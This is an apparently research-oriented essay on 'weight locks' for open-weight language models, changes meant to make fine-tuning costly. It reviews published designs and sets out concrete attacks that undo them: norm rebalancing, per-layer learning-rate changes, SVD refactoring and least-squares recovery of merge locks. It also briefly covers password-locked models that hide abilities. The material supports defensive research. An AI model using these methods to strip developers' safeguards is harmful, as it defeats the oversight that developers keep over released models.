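# Weight locks on open language models and how optimisation undoes them

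## What a weight lock is and what it must withstand

A language model computes its answers from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the model. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. A weight lock is a change that the developer makes to the weights or architecture before release, intended to make further training fail or cost much more while preserving the model's original answers. Researchers have tried several designs, all of which must withstand an attacker who has the whole model, can study how it differs from an ordinary one, and needs only one cheap way around the lock.

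### Why publish a model and then hinder its retraining

Open release brings a developer both users and scrutiny. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) write that users benefit because they can move the model between hardware and software platforms, audit it, reuse it as a checkpoint and fine-tune it. Their lock is meant to restrict only the fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add that open weights spread research and power more widely. Outside researchers could study the safety of DeepSeek R1, a model near the frontier at the time, because its developer had published the weights.

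The worry about open weights is that the developer loses control of the model. A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that behaves badly. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it rolled back an update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters, remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

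Developers also have a financial reason to lock weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, note that training a large model requires an enormous investment while adapting one costs little, so those who adapt it earn money that the original developer might have earned. If an adapted version produces harmful text, the public may still associate it with the original developer, who then faces reputational damage and possibly legal trouble.

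A licence can forbid all of this, but it can't stop the training run itself. The developer has a claim against anyone who breaks the terms, but can act on it only after learning who that person is, and nobody can centrally monitor copies that run on other people's machines. Weight locks are an attempt to add technical enforcement.

### Training in small numbers

Most locks, when they work, disrupt the arithmetic of training. A model with a single weight w, which turns the input 1 into the output w, is enough to show that arithmetic. Suppose pretraining, the original and expensive training, left w at 2, and fitting the new data requires w to be 2.2. Fine-tuning is then any process that moves w from 2 to 2.2.

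To change the weight w, the trainer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, such as ½(w − 2.2)². The gradient is the slope of the loss, w − 2.2, which is −0.2 at the start. Gradient descent repeatedly updates each weight by subtracting its slope times a fixed number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, w goes from 2 to 2.1, then to 2.15, and its distance from 2.2 halves at every step. With a learning rate of 2.5, every step overshoots 2.2 by more than the last, so w goes from 2 to 2.5, then to 1.75, then to 2.875, and training diverges.

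The largest learning rate the model tolerates depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes. The loss above has a curvature of 1, and any learning rate below 2 brings w closer to 2.2. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises the curvature to 100 and lowers the limit to 0.02. That alone is hardly an obstacle, because a trainer who also divides the learning rate by 100 takes exactly the same steps as before.

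Plain gradient descent is slow when the curvature is high in one direction and low in another. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. For two weights u and v with the loss ½(100u² + v²), the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 here. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for both weights, and the steep direction limits how large it can be. At a learning rate of 0.01, u reaches its best value in one step, but v's error falls by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall by 99%. With curvatures of 10,000 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, v needs about 46,000 steps.

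Textbook theory generalises the example. For a loss whose curvature always lies between μ and β, the number of plain gradient descent steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to β/μ, the condition number. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a defender who raises this number makes slow training possible but does not show that any particular attacker will train slowly. Adam, a common optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, is less sensitive to bad conditioning. On a small matrix exercise, Sakamoto and colleagues found that Adam converged at learning rates where plain gradient descent diverged, though bad conditioning still slowed Adam down.

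The defender can edit the weight matrices directly, but not the Hessian, which also depends on the data and the loss. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along different directions, and those factors are its singular values. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples one component of the input and halves the other, so its singular values are 3 and 0.5. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least a product that includes the largest singular value of a weight matrix. A chain of two weights shows the connection. If the output is w₂w₁ and the loss is ½(w₂w₁ − y)², the curvature with respect to w₁ is w₂², so raising w₂ from 1 to 10 raises that curvature from 1 to 100. In a full network, the product also includes terms for how well neighbouring matrices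 line up, and poor alignment can make the bound weak.

Rosati and colleagues also considered two alternatives to raising curvature as a way to slow training, but neither is promising. Starting the attacker far from any good solution is difficult because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes little compute. Points of high loss where gradient descent gets stuck are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and easy to escape by adding noise to the steps. If the defender raises curvature enough, however, the largest learning rate that avoids divergence becomes so small that the updates have no practical effect.

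### The definition, and the minimum inside it

Sakamoto and colleagues, working at Apple, defined a lock by two conditions. Let f be the original model and g the published one. First, g must stay useful: on every downstream task, its loss must be less than f's loss plus a small tolerance ε. Second, for every task and every target performance p, adapting g to reach p must take at least κ times the resources needed to adapt f to reach p, where κ, the locking factor, is greater than 1. The definition doesn't limit the resources the defender uses, because locking the model once covers every copy.

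Everything then turns on how one counts the attacker's cost. The definition takes the cheapest way that exists:

C(g → p) = min C(A), over all strategies A with perf(A(g)) ≥ p

Here C(A) is the compute that strategy A uses, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), A(g) is the model it produces, and perf is that model's score on the task. A strategy may be ordinary fine-tuning, an algebraic rewriting of the weights, the retraining of single modules, or a mixture of these. It has to be a procedure the attacker can carry out, so C(A) includes the compute used for any search. If one training run takes 20 GPU-hours and the sixteenth learning rate the attacker tries is the first to work, C(A) is 320 GPU-hours.

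Suppose that adapting an original model takes 10 GPU-hours, fine-tuning the locked version with the usual settings takes 1,000, and the search just described takes 320. If these were the only options, the locking factor would be 32. But suppose someone then finds that one GPU-hour of linear algebra turns the locked weights back into ordinary ones, which can be fine-tuned in the usual 10. The minimum falls to 11 GPU-hours and the locking factor to 1.1, even though fine-tuning the locked model with the usual settings still takes 1,000.

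For the same reason, experiments can refute a lock far more easily than they can confirm one. Each attack gives an upper bound on the minimum effort needed to break the lock. Only an argument that covers all strategies, including ones nobody has thought of yet, could give a lower bound. A defender who reports that a lock withstood six attacks has measured only the effort required by the easiest of those six. Comparing that with the effort of adapting the unlocked model is fair only if the defender searched as carefully for the easiest way to adapt it.

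Rosati and colleagues instead count the optimisation steps that fine-tuning takes, and Wang and colleagues measure how much fine-tuning improves the model. Both measures are reasonable if the attacker trains the model as released. Neither captures the linear algebra in the example above, which involves no training, so counting GPU-hours across all strategies is the stricter test.

Because the definition covers every task, a lock that met it would burden a linguist adapting the model to a rare language as much as it would burden a criminal. Sakamoto and colleagues openly accept this drawback. The benefit is that a malicious user could not avoid the burden by choosing different training data.

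Even a lock that satisfies both conditions has a weakness. The factor κ compares single adaptations, but an attacker may want many. Suppose recovering an ordinary model from the locked one takes 500 GPU-hours, and each adaptation afterwards takes 10. One task then takes 510 GPU-hours instead of 10, a factor of 51, while a hundred tasks take 1,500 instead of 1,000, a factor of 1.5. Sakamoto and colleagues note that attackers may also cooperate, with one recovering the model and giving it to the rest. Since nobody can recall published weights, the recipients would then need no more compute than if the model had never been locked.

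### The attacker

A weight lock has to be defined against a particular attacker, and Sakamoto and colleagues describe one. The attacker has all the published weights and knows the method the defender used to build the lock, but lacks the defender's private information, such as a random choice made during locking. The attacker also has far less computing power than is needed to pretrain the model or rebuild a comparable one.

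An adaptive attacker knows how the lock works and chooses the attack accordingly. The assumption that attackers have this knowledge comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an 1883 treatise on military ciphers that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, and cryptographers have since expected only the key to be secret. The principle suits open weights well because an attacker can examine the file for months without anybody noticing, and the developer cannot patch copies already in circulation once a weakness is found.

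Wang and colleagues propose a secret list of weights, called the mask, as one possible key. During pretraining they update only the weights on this list, and they then publish the finished weights but not the mask. They intend this to hinder people without the mask while leaving a way open for users the developer trusts. Such a secret protects the model only until an attacker can infer it from the weights or do without it.

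The limit on computing power is there because no lock could survive without it. Somebody with enough computing power to pretrain an equivalent model, or to distil this one by training a fresh model to reproduce its outputs, has no need to unlock it. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that pretraining and distillation take computing power of the same order of magnitude. Together these requirements cap the locking factor. If pretraining takes a million GPU-hours and fine-tuning takes 10, no lock can have a factor much above 100,000. Casper and colleagues, writing about policy, similarly argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the work onerous.

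How hard a weight lock must be to remove depends on who is trying to remove it. Rosati and colleagues separate a safety regime, which aims to prevent accidental misuse and harden existing safeguards, from a security regime, which involves motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A lock that an expert can remove in a minute is still of some use, because it might stop a person who runs a standard script, sees it fail and gives up. But it would not justify releasing a model that is dangerous in expert hands. Any claim that a lock makes such a release safe should be tested against an attacker who adapts to the lock.

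### Password locks, paid features and refusals

Several other devices called locks control who may use a model's abilities rather than who may retrain it. *ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one for image models. It uses an image generator to redraw 95% of the training pictures according to a short text prompt, such as one asking for oil pastel, and keeps their correct labels. It leaves the other 5% unedited and gives them wrong labels. The resulting model works properly only on pictures that the user has edited in the same way, so the prompt serves as a key. Across six classification data sets, average accuracy on unedited pictures fell from 93.94% to 5.72%. This drop is intended to make a stolen model useless, but it means that the model fails the first condition of a weight lock.

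A language model can be trained to hide an ability from anyone who lacks a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a training set in which each problem appears twice, once with the password around it and a strong model's answer, and once with a wrong password or none and a weak model's answer. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning reactivates such hidden abilities when the attacker has the weights. A weight lock, by contrast, should obstruct this fine-tuning.

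Locket, a scheme for selling features such as mathematics or programming one at a time, does not use a password. The provider keeps the model on its own servers and attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse requests for any feature the customer has not bought. Several adapters together can make the model refuse everything, so He and colleagues cap the largest singular value of the combined adapter in each layer. They report that the model refused all locked requests and that attacks using cleverly worded prompts succeeded at most 5% of the time. This protection does not carry over to open weights, because the adapters sit on top of an unchanged base model and anyone who held the files could leave them off.

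Refusal training, the usual way developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, changes the model's answers but does nothing in particular to make its weights harder to train. A weight lock is meant to make the answers harder to change without altering them. Developers can combine the two, using refusal training to set the behaviour and a lock to preserve it. Tamper-resistant training tries to do both at once by training safeguards to survive later fine-tuning.

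### Ways to attack a lock

An adaptive attacker has five main routes, here roughly in order of cost, and the cheapest one that works determines the locking factor.

1. The attacker reverses the algebra: if the defender rescaled or multiplied the weights in a way that cancels out, the attacker computes an equivalent set of weights that trains normally.
2. The attacker changes the optimiser or the learning rate, since a lock that defeats one training recipe may have little effect on another.
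3. The attacker changes the training objective, choosing a loss or an order of tasks that the defender did not prepare for.
4. The attacker trains a replacement module, an ordinary component that imitates the locked one, and then fine-tunes the repaired model; this is reverse distillation, and it matters most against locks that alter the architecture.
5. The attacker trains a new model, either from scratch or on the outputs of the locked one, at a price that no lock can raise.

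## Locks made from weight symmetries

The simplest weight locks use weight symmetries and need no training. A weight symmetry is a change of parameters that does not alter the function the network computes, and every large network has many of them. A defender can use one to convert the pretrained weights into ones that train badly, and publish those instead. The model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. But an attacker can use the same algebra to convert the published weights into ones that train better.

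### Two ways to change weights and keep the answers

Take two layers of a network with a ReLU between them. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If the layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, they turn an input x into W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying a number by a positive constant a never changes its sign, so ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z). The defender can therefore divide one layer by a and multiply the next by a:

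(aW₂) ReLU(a⁻¹W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Setting a = 100 divides the entries of W₁ by 100 and multiplies those of W₂ by 100. The output stays the same, but a small change to W₁ now affects the output 100 times as much.

Where two matrices follow each other with nothing in between, the defender has more freedom and can insert any invertible matrix A together with its inverse:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

Rescaling by a is the special case where A is the identity matrix divided by a. A general A also mixes the rows of W₁, so neither published matrix has to resemble its original.

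Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, has two such places in every head (a layer runs many heads in parallel). Multiplying queries by keys determines which positions matter to each other, and a value matrix followed by an output matrix passes the information along. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), each head has one invertible matrix that can be chosen freely for the query–key pair and another for the value–output pair, without changing the model's output. The heads can also be reordered without changing it.

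### What a modern transformer allows

Many recent open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use SwiGLU layers instead of ReLU ones. A SwiGLU layer computes W_down((W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The defender cannot rescale the gate matrix, because σ(az) is not aσ(z). But the path through W_up is linear, so the defender can multiply each of its hidden channels by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of W_down by the same number without changing the output, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. Reordering the hidden channels also leaves the output unchanged, provided all three matrices use the new order. Some older transformers use GELU, another smooth function, without a separate linear path. In *Same Function, Different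 Trajectory*, Kim (2026) lists their feed-forward layers as having no exact rescaling.

Attention now also allows fewer choices of inserted matrix on the query–key side. Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. The inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with those rotations. A single scale factor does, and so does a separate rotation and scaling within each plane that the embedding rotates, but a general invertible matrix does not. Some models, such as Qwen3, also normalise each query and key before comparing them, which rules out most of the remaining choices. Neither feature affects the value–output pair, so that pair is the natural place for an inserted matrix. In models where several heads share one value matrix, the defender has to use the same A for the whole group.

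RMSNorm, the usual normalisation step, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. If there are no gains, the defender can therefore rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. *ARO* (2026) derives this symmetry. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains in place and allows reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. The gains restrict the defender only slightly, since the defender can first multiply them into the next matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes out the rotation with the normalisation's parameters included.

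Only some of these symmetries can slow training. Rotations and reorderings don't change the singular values, and plain gradient descent from a rotated starting point takes the same steps, rotated. Reordering doesn't affect Adam either. A lock on fine-tuning therefore has to use rescaling, or an inserted matrix that stretches some directions more than others.

### How rescaling slows gradient descent

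As an example, a chain of two weights has output w₁w₂, which should equal 2, and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The loss's curvature in each weight is the square of the other weight, so both curvatures are 1 at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The mixed second derivative, 2w₁w₂ − 2, is zero there, so the two curvatures fully describe the Hessian.

Locking the chain with a = 100 gives w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100. The output is still 1, but the curvatures are now 10,000 and 0.0001. One has risen by a factor of a² and the other has fallen by the same factor, so the condition number has gone from 1 to a⁴, or 100 million.

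Sakamoto and colleagues prove a version of this for matrices. Their loss is the squared difference between a product W₁W₂ and a target M. After dividing W₁ by a and multiplying W₂ by a, they obtain

condition number ≥ a⁴ · σ_max(W₂)² / σ_min(W₁)²

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. The proof compares the part of the Hessian that belongs to W₁, which grows by a², with the part that belongs to W₂, which shrinks by a². That comparison is valid where the loss has no negative curvature.

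Gradient descent solves the locked chain in one step despite the condition number of 100 million. The slope for w₁ is (1 − 2) × 100 = −100, so with a learning rate of 0.0001, w₁ rises by 0.01 to 0.02. The other weight, w₂, moves by a millionth, and the output is now 2.00000002. The nearly flat direction did not slow descent because w₂ did not need to move.

The lock slows training when another weight uses the same learning rate. If the network also has an unscaled weight v with loss ½v², the curvatures of w₁ and v are 10,000 and 1, as in the earlier example. At a learning rate of 0.0001, v therefore again needs about 46,000 steps to cut its error a hundredfold. Before the lock, a rate of 0.25 suited the whole network, and v needed 17 steps.

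So the lock works by slowing learning in the parameters it left unchanged. High curvature or a high condition number alone does not prove that learning is slow. At any exact solution of w₁w₂ = 2, scaling one weight up and the other down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the condition number is infinite, locked or not. The slow directions hinder an attacker only if they contain something the attacker has to learn.

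### Plain gradient descent against Adam

In the small matrix exercise mentioned earlier, Sakamoto and colleagues compared the two optimisers using two random 64-by-64 matrices and a random target for their product. They trained from the original starting point and from one rescaled with a = 100, at three learning rates, and repeated each run with five random seeds. With plain SGD, the rescaled problem diverged at the two larger rates. At the smallest, it stayed stable but levelled off at a loss orders of magnitude above that of the unscaled problem. Adam converged from the rescaled start at all three rates, though more slowly than from the original.

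Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the SGD result to the gradient of the enlarged matrix, which rescaling makes a hundred times smaller, so that this matrix is in effect frozen and all the fitting happens in the shrunken one. A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so the shrunken matrix could in principle still reach the target alone. But it learns slowly along the directions that the enlarged matrix stretches least, and without rescaling the enlarged matrix could also have changed to improve the fit.

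Adam weakens the lock because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Every weight then moves by roughly the learning rate per step, whether its gradient is large or small. In the small example, with a learning rate of 0.001, w₁ goes from 0.01 to 0.02 in about ten steps, and v moves as fast as it would have without the lock.

The lock still hinders training under Adam because it changes the size of the weights but not the size of Adam's steps. A step of 0.001 is a tenth of w₁ and changes the output by 0.1, so w₁ will hover around its target instead of settling. In the unlocked chain, the same step changes the output by only 0.002. Matching that precision requires a learning rate about fifty times lower, which slows v by the same factor. This slowdown grows in proportion to a, rather than a² as under plain gradient descent. Kim derives the same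 relation for whole matrices, where the enlarged matrix's movement relative to its size falls by a factor of a² under gradient descent and a under Adam.

Kim also measured the effect on real language models, in a study of training rather than locks. After 10,000 steps of training, Kim reset the optimiser of a 123.8-million-parameter model and rescaled its matrix pairs, more strongly in deeper layers. The loss changed by less than 0.0001. After another 5,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the untouched copy had a perplexity of 20.84 and the rescaled copy had 24.62. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each update, a 101-million-parameter model ended at 58.32 when rescaled and 24.15 when not. Both comparisons kept the training settings fixed, so they don't show how much compute an attacker would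 need after looking for better settings.

An attacker who knows a can cancel the lock without editing any weights. Under plain gradient descent, the attacker can divide the learning rate of the shrunken matrix by a² and multiply that of the enlarged one by a². Each step then matches the step the original model would have taken. For AdamW the factors are a instead of a², and Kim shows that two other settings, the weight decay and the constant that prevents division by zero, have to change in the opposite direction. Training libraries routinely accept a separate learning rate for each group of parameters, so this takes almost no extra work.

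### Undoing both locks

Rebalancing is easier because the attacker doesn't need to know a. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the two matrices have norms n₁ and n₂, the attacker computes c = √(n₁/n₂), divides the first matrix by c and multiplies the second by c. This makes the norms equal without changing the function. In the locked chain, n₁ = 0.01 and n₂ = 100, so c = 0.01 and both weights return to 1. Scaling every hidden channel differently doesn't help the defender, since the attacker can balance each channel separately.

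Rebalancing doesn't necessarily restore the original weights. If the original chain had been w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the attacker would still arrive at 1 and 1, which trains at least as well. Kim proves that each pair has exactly one balanced version, whatever factor the defender chose. In the 123.8-million-parameter experiment, rebalancing at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards brought the final perplexity to 20.85, almost exactly the same as the untouched copy's. When Kim fine-tuned GPT-2 774M from its released weights and from a rescaled copy, balancing both at the start made the two runs identical.

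Equal norms do not remove every inserted matrix. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the defender inserts the matrix A with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1). The published matrices are

AW₁ = [3, 100; 0, 1] and W₂A⁻¹ = [3, −300; 0, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their norms are about 100 and 300, and dividing one by √3 while multiplying the other by √3 would make them equal without making either matrix any better behaved. But their product is still diagonal, with entries 9 and 1, because the inserted matrix cancels.

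The attacker therefore works from the product. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the attacker can split the product into two new factors, UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ. In the example, each factor is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so the attacker happens to recover the originals. In general the new factors differ from the originals, but they depend only on the product, in which A cancels. Each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so neither factor is stretched more than necessary.

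In a transformer, the attacker does this for the value–output pair of each head and keeps only as many singular values as the head has dimensions. Where heads share a value matrix, the attacker stacks their output matrices and decomposes the stack. The 8-billion-parameter model that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 dimensions. Decomposing all its value–output pairs takes on the order of 10¹² arithmetic operations, about as many as the model uses to read a hundred tokens or fewer. This is negligible compared with any real fine-tuning run, so the locking factor is close to 1.

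Rotary embeddings do not protect a lock on the query and key weights. They prevent the attacker from refactoring the query–key product freely without changing the model's answers, but they also prevent the defender from inserting a general matrix there. The attacker can still balance any scaling the defender applied within each rotated plane.

Rounding also limits how harsh an inserted matrix the defender can use without damaging the model. Publishers often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. In the example above, the answers stay correct only because two terms of size 300 cancel exactly. If the entries are rounded to three digits, the leftover error could be as large as the entries that matter.

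### The same symmetries against model merging

Other developers have used these symmetries to stop people from merging models. Merging requires no training. To merge two models fine-tuned from the same base, a person subtracts the base weights from each, adds the two differences together, and adds a multiple of the sum back to the base. The merged model can often do the tasks that both models were fine-tuned for. This works because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so corresponding weights in the two models still play similar roles.

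Applying a symmetry to one model's weights breaks the correspondence between models that merging relies on. For example, the chain (1, 1) and its locked version (0.01, 100) both output 1, but their average, (0.505, 50.5), outputs about 25.5. Reordering one model's hidden channels also disrupts merging, because averaging then combines unrelated channels, but it has no effect on fine-tuning. A lock can therefore prevent merging without offering any protection against retraining.

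Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) built the first such lock, PaRaMS, in *Disrupting Model Merging*. It reorders the hidden units of each feed-forward layer to move the weights as far as possible from the base model's, and multiplies the channels of each attention head by random factors. Wei and colleagues then attacked their own lock. An attacker with the public base model can search for the reordering that brings the weights closest to the base model's, using the defender's calculation but minimising the distance instead of maximising it. A similar fit recovers the scale factors.

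*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the secret mask described earlier) presents MergeLock, which inserts a full invertible matrix into both attention pairs. Each matrix is the product of a random matrix, a reordering and a scaling, and differs between layers and heads. The defender keeps these matrices as a secret key so that authorised users can restore the mergeable model. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base, compared with 20.1 for PaRaMS and 270.3 for MergeLock.

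MergeLock resisted its designers' recovery attempt, but that attempt used only rotations. A rotation cannot undo a stretch, so even the best one left the weights 237.5 away from the base. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. It uses least squares to find the matrix T that brings WT closest to W_base, where W is a published attention matrix and W_base is its counterpart in the public base model. Fine-tuning changes weights by a hundredth to a thousandth of their size, so T is close to the inverse of whatever the defender inserted. For reordered feed-forward units, the paper matches each unit to the most similar one in the base.

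| Lock | Attack | Test | Merged score without lock | With lock | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Matching to the base (Wei and colleagues) | Image classification | 84.13 | 7.12 | 80.32 |
| MergeLock | Best rotation (Wang and colleagues) | Image classification | 78.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| PaRaMS | Least squares and matching (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen2-7B, three text benchmarks | 49.10 | 3.08 | 48.93 |
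| MergeLock | Least squares (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen2-7B, three text benchmarks | 49.10 | 2.26 | 49.01 |

MergeLock thus went from apparently robust to almost fully reversible when the attacker could use a slightly larger family of matrices. The scores after merging show that the attack recovers what fine-tuning taught, but the accompanying theory does not. Guo and colleagues prove that their error in recovering an attention matrix is at most the size of the change that fine-tuning made, a bound that returning the base model would also satisfy.

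### Whether hiding the change helps

Keeping the inserted matrix secret does not help against retraining, since the singular value decomposition never uses it. Secrecy helps against merging only until the attacker compares the weights with a public base. Hiding the lock's existence is no better, because an attacker can apply the remedy to every model without checking for a lock. Guo and colleagues treated all the candidate models this way, and the merged image models averaged 67.17% across their tasks, compared with 67.23% without any lock or attack. Rebalancing also does little harm to ordinary models. When Kim applied it to a 101-million-parameter model that nobody had rescaled, perplexity changed from 22.88 to 22.91. An imbalance does not prove that a model is locked, since query and key norms in Pythia 410M, an ordinary open model, drifted apart by a factor of up to about six during pretraining.

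A defender can add changes that no symmetry will reverse. Wei and colleagues set a random 10% of the weights to zero after applying PaRaMS, which cut their attack's result from 80.32% to 64.35% but also lowered the model's own accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%. They could still recover 82.27% by training a fresh copy of the base model on the locked model's answers, though they considered this impractical because it takes more resources than ordinary fine-tuning and needs suitable data. Guo and colleagues' stronger attack needed no such training, and on Qwen2-7B it brought the version with random zeros back to 47.79, against 49.10 for an unlocked model.

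Their own countermeasure makes the public base model less useful to an attacker. During fine-tuning, a penalty pushes the attention weights away from the base, aiming for a distance of 5% of the base weights' size. The defender then inserts the secret matrices. On the smaller of two image models, their attack recovered a merged accuracy of 27.42% against this defence, compared with 66.39% against MergeLock, and the locked model's own accuracy fell only from 88.81% to 88.11%. However, inserting the secret matrices doesn't change the products of paired attention matrices, so an attack that compared those products with the base might do better than one that treats each matrix separately.

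*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) also moves the defence into fine-tuning, partly on the grounds that symmetry locks rewrite the full set of weights and so do not suit adapter-only releases. That objection is a little too strong, because an adapter is often itself a product of two small matrices that can be rescaled. Wei and colleagues rescaled such a pair in Llama 2 and lowered merged accuracy on one task from 96.1% to 52.7%.

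None of these additions does much to stop retraining, because someone who wants to fine-tune the model needs only weights that train well and can compute them from the published file alone. Distance from the base does make merging harder, since merging requires lining up the model's weights with those of another model.

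## Locks found by optimisation: penalties, barriers and hidden masks

Rescaling and inserted matrices fail as locks because an attacker can undo them with simple algebra. A defender might instead let training choose the lock. As Sakamoto and colleagues explain, a configuration found by training can itself serve as the secret. An attacker who knows the method still lacks the random choices and data behind that run, and would have to solve a hard optimisation problem to recover the original weights exactly.

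However, an attacker can use any weights that give the same answers and take the normal amount of compute to train, so hiding the original weights protects the model only if all such substitutes are also hard to find.

Learned locks come in three kinds. A penalty lock adjusts the existing weights to maximise some measure of training difficulty. A barrier lock adds a module that stops gradients from passing back through the network. A mask lock leaves a secret set of weights untrained throughout pretraining.

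### Penalty locks

To build a penalty lock, the defender chooses a measure of training difficulty, Ω, and solves

maximise Ω(θ) subject to L(θ) < L(θ₀) + ε

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, L is a loss that measures how good the model's answers are, and ε is the worsening the defender will accept. In practice the defender usually minimises L − λΩ, where the number λ sets how much difficulty counts against quality. The choice of L matters too. Sakamoto and colleagues warn that a defender who uses the loss on one task may preserve that task while damaging others.

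Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) use the condition number as Ω in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. Their attacker does linear probing, which means keeping the published network fixed and training only a linear layer on its outputs. Their defence, which they call immunisation, targets one harmful task and should leave other tasks as easy to learn as before, so it is narrower than a weight lock that covers every task.

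If the published network is a single matrix θ and the attacker minimises squared error, the Hessian of the probe is θᵀKθ, up to a constant factor. Here K = XᵀX, where X holds the attacker's data, and K measures how strongly the data vary in each direction. Suppose there are two features and K is diagonal, with entries (1, 100) for the pretraining task and (100, 1) for the harmful task, so both condition numbers are 100. If θ multiplies the second feature by 0.1, the diagonals of θᵀKθ are (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), which gives a condition number of 1 for the pretraining task and 10,000 for the harmful one.

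This works only because the two data sets vary in different directions. If they had the same K, θ would help or hinder both equally. Zheng and colleagues show that the effect depends on the angles between θ's principal directions and those of each data set, and that no θ can achieve both aims when the two data sets align perfectly.

Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary pretraining loss, a term that lowers the condition number for the pretraining task, and a term that raises it for the harmful task. For a Hessian H with n non-zero singular values, the raising term is

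R(H) = 1 / (‖H‖² / 2n − σ_min² / 2)

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. The denominator is half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest one, so making R smaller spreads the singular values apart. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on this term alone always raises the condition number, provided that only one singular value is the smallest. The guarantee does not carry over to all three parts together, and they balance those by tuning.

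They tested the method on neutral tasks. In a set of house records with 79 features, they made sale price hard to learn and kept lot area easy. Compared with using the raw features, the condition number rose by a factor of 19 for sale price and fell by a factor of 19 for lot area. The method also worked on all 90 pairings of handwritten-digit recognition tasks. Results were less consistent on image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they obstructed car-model recognition, the condition number for a small convolutional network rose by a factor of 2.4 and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.24% to 62.36%. For a vision transformer, the condition number rose by a factor of 7.9 and accuracy increased slightly, from 81.78% to 82.79%.

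In the linear case, an attacker can avoid the slow training by using linear algebra to solve for the exact minimum of the squared error, a trivial calculation with 79 features. An attacker who prefers gradient descent can first rescale each feature to the same average size. In the two-feature example, this lowers the harmful task's condition number from 10,000 to 1, which is better than before the defender intervened. The analysis also keeps the feature extractor fixed, so it gives little evidence that immunisation would stop attackers who retrain the whole network.

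*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and revises its theory. Zheng and colleagues had relied on the textbook worst-case guarantee, which gives only an upper limit on how far the weights can be from the best ones after a given number of steps. Training can progress much faster than this worst case, as it did on the rescaled chain.

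Nguyen and colleagues therefore also derive a lower bound on the remaining excess loss. The bound is a slowly shrinking share of the initial excess loss, minus a sum of squared gradient lengths from the steps taken so far. To keep it high, the defender needs a large condition number and small gradients. The proof assumes positive curvature everywhere and gradients computed on the full data set, neither of which holds when people fine-tune language models.

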